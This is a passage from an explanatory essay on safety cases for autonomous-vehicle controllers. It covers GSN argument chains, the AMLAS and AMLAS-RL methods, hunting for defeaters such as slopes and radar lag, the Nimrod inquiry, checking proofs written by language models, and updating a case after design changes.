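  - Operation: the company notices when an assumption stops being true. Evidence: the readings each car reports.
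    - Assumption: someone reviews the reports and can take the cars off the road.

The claims from "Requirement" to "Code" form a chain, so the argument they make fails if any one of them fails. If the true spare distance is negative, the estimate is below 2 m, so the tree brakes hard, and the rest follows from the formula. The tests and the monitor support the top claim separately.

Writing the case down also shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim that larger errors never occur. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 comparisons without a larger error show only that such errors affect fewer than 0.1% of readings. At ten readings a second, 0.1% is one bad reading every 100 seconds. The engineers can fix this by measuring how long errors last and showing that the 0.5 s response time allows for them.

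The safety case also needs reasons to trust the evidence, such as who calibrated the laser. Hawkins puts these reasons in separate confidence arguments, linked to the claims they concern, because mixing them into the main argument makes it long and hides how the engineers control the risk.

### AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for producing such an argument during development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage comes with a GSN pattern, an argument template that engineers complete with their own claims and evidence. If a stage reveals a problem, they return to an earlier stage.

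Paterson and colleagues use the example of a network that detects stop signs. One requirement limits false detections to under 1% of camera frames. At 30 frames a second, the network could still report a nonexistent stop sign about every three seconds, so the software that receives the detections has to filter them. The second stage translates this and two other requirements into a single accuracy score of at least 0.90. A combined score can hide a failure on one requirement, so they also ask the developers to show that each requirement is met.

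AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from labelled data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. Neither version specifically covers symbolic controllers, but the last column shows what would change for them.

| Stage | AMLAS | Change in AMLAS-RL | Further change for a tree or program |
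|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assign safety requirements to the learned component | None | None |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable terms | They concern sequences of actions, so they stay close to the requirements for the whole system | Some become conditions on single leaves, such as "brake hard below 2 m" |
| 3. Data | Specify data for development, testing and verification | Plans for training, testing and verification replace the data sets | The plans also cover the teacher network, or the prompts and scores that guide a search |
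| 4. Learning | Train candidates and record design decisions | The record includes the reward function | It also includes rejected trees or programs |
| 5. Verification | A separate team tests the model on new data and proves what it can | The tests look beyond the reward and target dangerous situations | Proofs about the whole controller become more practical |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component in the full system and monitor it | The error log records sequences of actions | Engineers check thresholds, units and rounding in the compiled code |

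Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle with a neural controller. The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. It met all three requirements in the developers' trials. The verification plan, which developers do not see, added a probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour and trials that started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle.

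| Result | Requirement | Developers' trials (1,000) | Random trials (500) | Trials near the obstacle (250) | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The random trials showed no sign of the problem, which is a good argument for targeted tests.

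However, these figures do not establish that either requirement is met. A success rate of 60.8% over 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of 57 to 65%, so the true rate could be below the required 60%. The second requirement limits the steps spent in unsafe zones in every mission, but the results are averages. If half the missions spent no steps in unsafe zones and the other half spent 31, the average would still be 15.5. The probabilistic model adds little independent support because its probabilities come from 5,000 further trials in simulation.

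### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting challenges, which give evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which show that the argument does not support it. He asks engineers to look for both each time they add a level of claims. Looking early matters because engineers have a reason to defend a case once they have completed it.

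The worked case has at least three defeaters. One is that the operating domain does not mention hills. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of braking, which rebuts the assumption that the brakes deliver 6 m/s². The safe distance at 20 m/s rises from 24 m to 28 m. The proof therefore no longer rules out a crash, though one would not necessarily follow, because the formula also allows for acceleration that this tree would not command at such a gap. The engineers can exclude steep roads, or use 5 m/s² in the formula and keep a 32 m gap on every road.

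Another defeater undercuts the evidence about the state estimate. Suppose both cars drove at steady speeds in all 3,000 laser comparisons. Software that smooths radar readings lags behind sudden changes. If it lags by an eighth of a second while the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it overestimates that vehicle's speed by 1 m/s. At 20 m/s, this makes the spare distance look 2.6 m larger than it is, which alone exceeds the 2 m limit. The engineers have to repeat the comparisons during hard braking. If the other errors stay within 2 m, raising the hard-braking threshold from 2 m to 5 m would cover both those errors and the lag.

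The monitor has its own sensor but uses the same brakes as the tree. Suppose worn brakes can slow the car at only 4.5 m/s². It is following another car, both at 20 m/s, and the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s² just as the spare distance falls to 2 m. Even if the tree and the monitor both command hard braking in time, the car hits the one ahead at nearly 6 m/s. The argument that the monitor provides a second line of defence therefore fails for brake faults. The morning brake test suggested earlier would address this, and the safety case should include it as evidence.

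An assessor also has to check that each proof matches its claim. The AMLAS pattern for verification separates three questions: whether the proof succeeds, whether the formal property expresses the intended requirement, and whether the formal model represents the real component and its surroundings. The delivery vehicle example shows why the second question matters. Imrie and colleagues use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but their printed formulas swap the two, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and success in at most 10%. The published results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the paper, but verification software would have checked the swapped formulas without detecting it.

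People who write a safety case tend to miss such mistakes in it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Independent reviewers therefore need access to the car, the raw data and the code as well as the finished argument. The company can measure how well the reviewers work by planting a few errors and counting how many they find.

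Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking that the argument is logically sound before using probabilities to weigh the evidence. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims in the chain, and the doubts are independent, their confidence in all four together is only 81%. Even that figure is easy to overrate, because it would have been just as high before anyone thought of hills. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support their methods with an example that produces a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment. A list of open defeaters gives a regulator more to act on than a single percentage.

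### When a language model writes everything

Language models can already write controllers, proofs and plausible safety arguments. If the same model writes all three, one error can affect them all. For example, a model that fails to account for hills may leave them out of the simulator, the theorem and the list of hazards, and the three will be consistent with one another despite the omission.

A proof checker such as Lean, like the certificates of Cao and colleagues, removes the need to trust the language model's reasoning. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects each step is small enough for experts to examine closely.

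The definitions behind a theorem can still make it worthless. Lean's natural numbers are the whole numbers from zero upwards, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If the language model defines the gap as a natural number and states the safety theorem as "the gap is never below zero", Lean will accept a one-line proof for any controller, including one that always accelerates. Lean also cannot check whether the brakes deliver 6 m/s² or whether anyone carried out the 3,000 laser comparisons.

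A person who did not work with the language model should therefore write the theorem and its definitions, or at least read them line by line. They are usually much shorter than the proof. A second check is to break the controller deliberately, for example by making the hard-braking leaf accelerate, and confirm that the theorem becomes false. The theorem about natural numbers would fail this check because it would stay true. For measurements, the case should link to the original recordings so that a reviewer can repeat the calculation and question the people who did the tests.

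Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose separate tools for building a safety case and for validating it. A government body or an accredited third party would use the validation tools. This separation would help only if the validator did not depend on the same language model as the builder. Even a model from another company may have learned from similar texts and may overlook the same hazards, so people with driving or maintenance experience and tests on real roads remain important.

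### Nimrod and paper safety

Critics of safety cases argue that people can write persuasive ones for dangerous machines. A strong example is the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

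*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry by the inquiry's author, describes what went wrong. The manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. They left 40% of the risks open or without proper controls, including the one that caused the fire. The inquiry found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People could easily make the same assumption about a controller with a long record of clean tests.

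Haddon-Cave also warned that GSN can become a "self-fulfilling prophesy", since the diagram starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, and he had seen diagrams that were yards long. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and his inquiry concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" and giving operators and maintenance crews a major part in writing them. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases.

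Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, criticised safety cases more broadly. She argued that they encourage confirmation bias, that companies often write them after the design is finished, and that they become paperwork. She also wrote that offshore oil and some other industries using them had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation: A review* that published data did not support the claim about accidents, and that the remedy for bias is a regulator who challenges each case. Wilkinson had helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules, so he knew the system well but was also defending his own work.

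He cites a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The study reviewed literature on perceived benefits, so it cannot show how many accidents the rules prevented.

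Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, judge the evidence that safety cases are valuable to be poor, although all three work on them. Better evidence does not seem to exist, because major accidents are rare, companies seldom publish their safety cases, and researchers lack comparison groups. Habli and colleagues point out that weak evidence does not show that safety cases fail, and that most other safety activities lack good evidence too. They propose comparing safety cases with rival approaches, such as detailed technical standards, and studying how each affects engineers' decisions.

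Requiring safety cases by law may make companies more likely to write them only to comply. Beuse and Lieu (2023) oppose a requirement for this reason in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, which describes the safety cases of their employer, the self-driving vehicle company Aurora. Aurora also has a commercial interest in flexible rules. The UN regulation now requires a safety case, so its effect will depend largely on how rigorously the authorities question the safety cases they receive.

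An authority could begin by asking which design decisions the safety case changed, because a case that took months of work and changed nothing about the machine is probably just paperwork. In the worked example, the search for defeaters led to either a limit on slopes or a longer following distance, as well as new radar measurements and a regular brake test.

### Keeping the case up to date

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, recommend giving claims safety performance indicators, which are measurements that reveal when a claim may be false. In the worked case, an indicator could count how often the radar and the monitor's sensor disagree by more than 2 m, which could reveal a faulty radar before it causes a crash. Wagner and Carlan also want software to trace which claims depend on a piece of evidence, so that engineers know what to review after a change.

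A finished tree changes only when its owner changes it, even if a language model wrote it. This is an advantage over systems that call an outside language model while they run, because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier may update that model without the system owner's control. How much of the safety evidence still holds after a change to the tree depends on what changed.

| Change | What survives | What engineers have to repeat |
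|---|---|---|
| The acceleration threshold moves from 25 m to 30 m | The proof, the sensor measurements, and simulated runs in which the spare distance never lay between 25 and 30 m | Other simulated runs, the code check at the threshold, and tests of the whole car |
| The car gets a new computer or compiler | The requirement and the proof | Code checks, response times, and tests of the whole car |
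| The car gets a new radar | The requirement, the proof and the code checks for the tree | Measurements of errors and delays, tests of the whole car, and the search for faults that affect both sensors |
| The operating domain includes wet roads | The code checks for the tree | The hazard analysis, the braking assumptions, the sensor measurements in rain, and tests of the whole car |

The last change is the most expensive, since the safe distance on a wet road is more than twice as long.

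Changes in who supervises a vehicle also affect the safety case. Beuse and Lieu explain that Aurora's case for test drives contains claims about hiring and training the person on board. When the company removes that person, it drops those claims and adds others, such as the claim that the vehicle can reach a safe state by itself after a fault.

Editing a single leaf can affect most of the safety case. Suppose passengers complain about harsh braking, and an engineer changes the hard-braking leaf from 6 m/s² to 5 m/s². The safe distance formula still assumes 6 m/s², so the proof fails. A road test might not reveal this. In the earlier scenario, with the car ahead braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, the edited car brakes after 0.5 s and stops 0.9 m behind it if the distance estimate is accurate. If the estimate is 2 m too high, which the case allows, the edited car hits the one ahead at about 3 m/s.

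The engineers therefore also have to put 5 m/s² into the formula, which raises the safe distance at 20 m/s to 32 m. The spare distance is the tree's only input, so the range of gaps that leads to each of the three leaves changes too. The radar measurements are still valid, and so are the brake tests, because brakes that can deliver 6 m/s² can also deliver 5 m/s². But the 3,000 random approaches were run with a car that followed about 8 m closer, so the engineers have to repeat them.

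Changing the acceleration leaf from 2 to 2.5 m/s² would have much smaller effects. The formula already allows for 3 m/s², so the proof would still hold, and the engineers could keep every simulated run in which the spare distance never exceeded 25 m.
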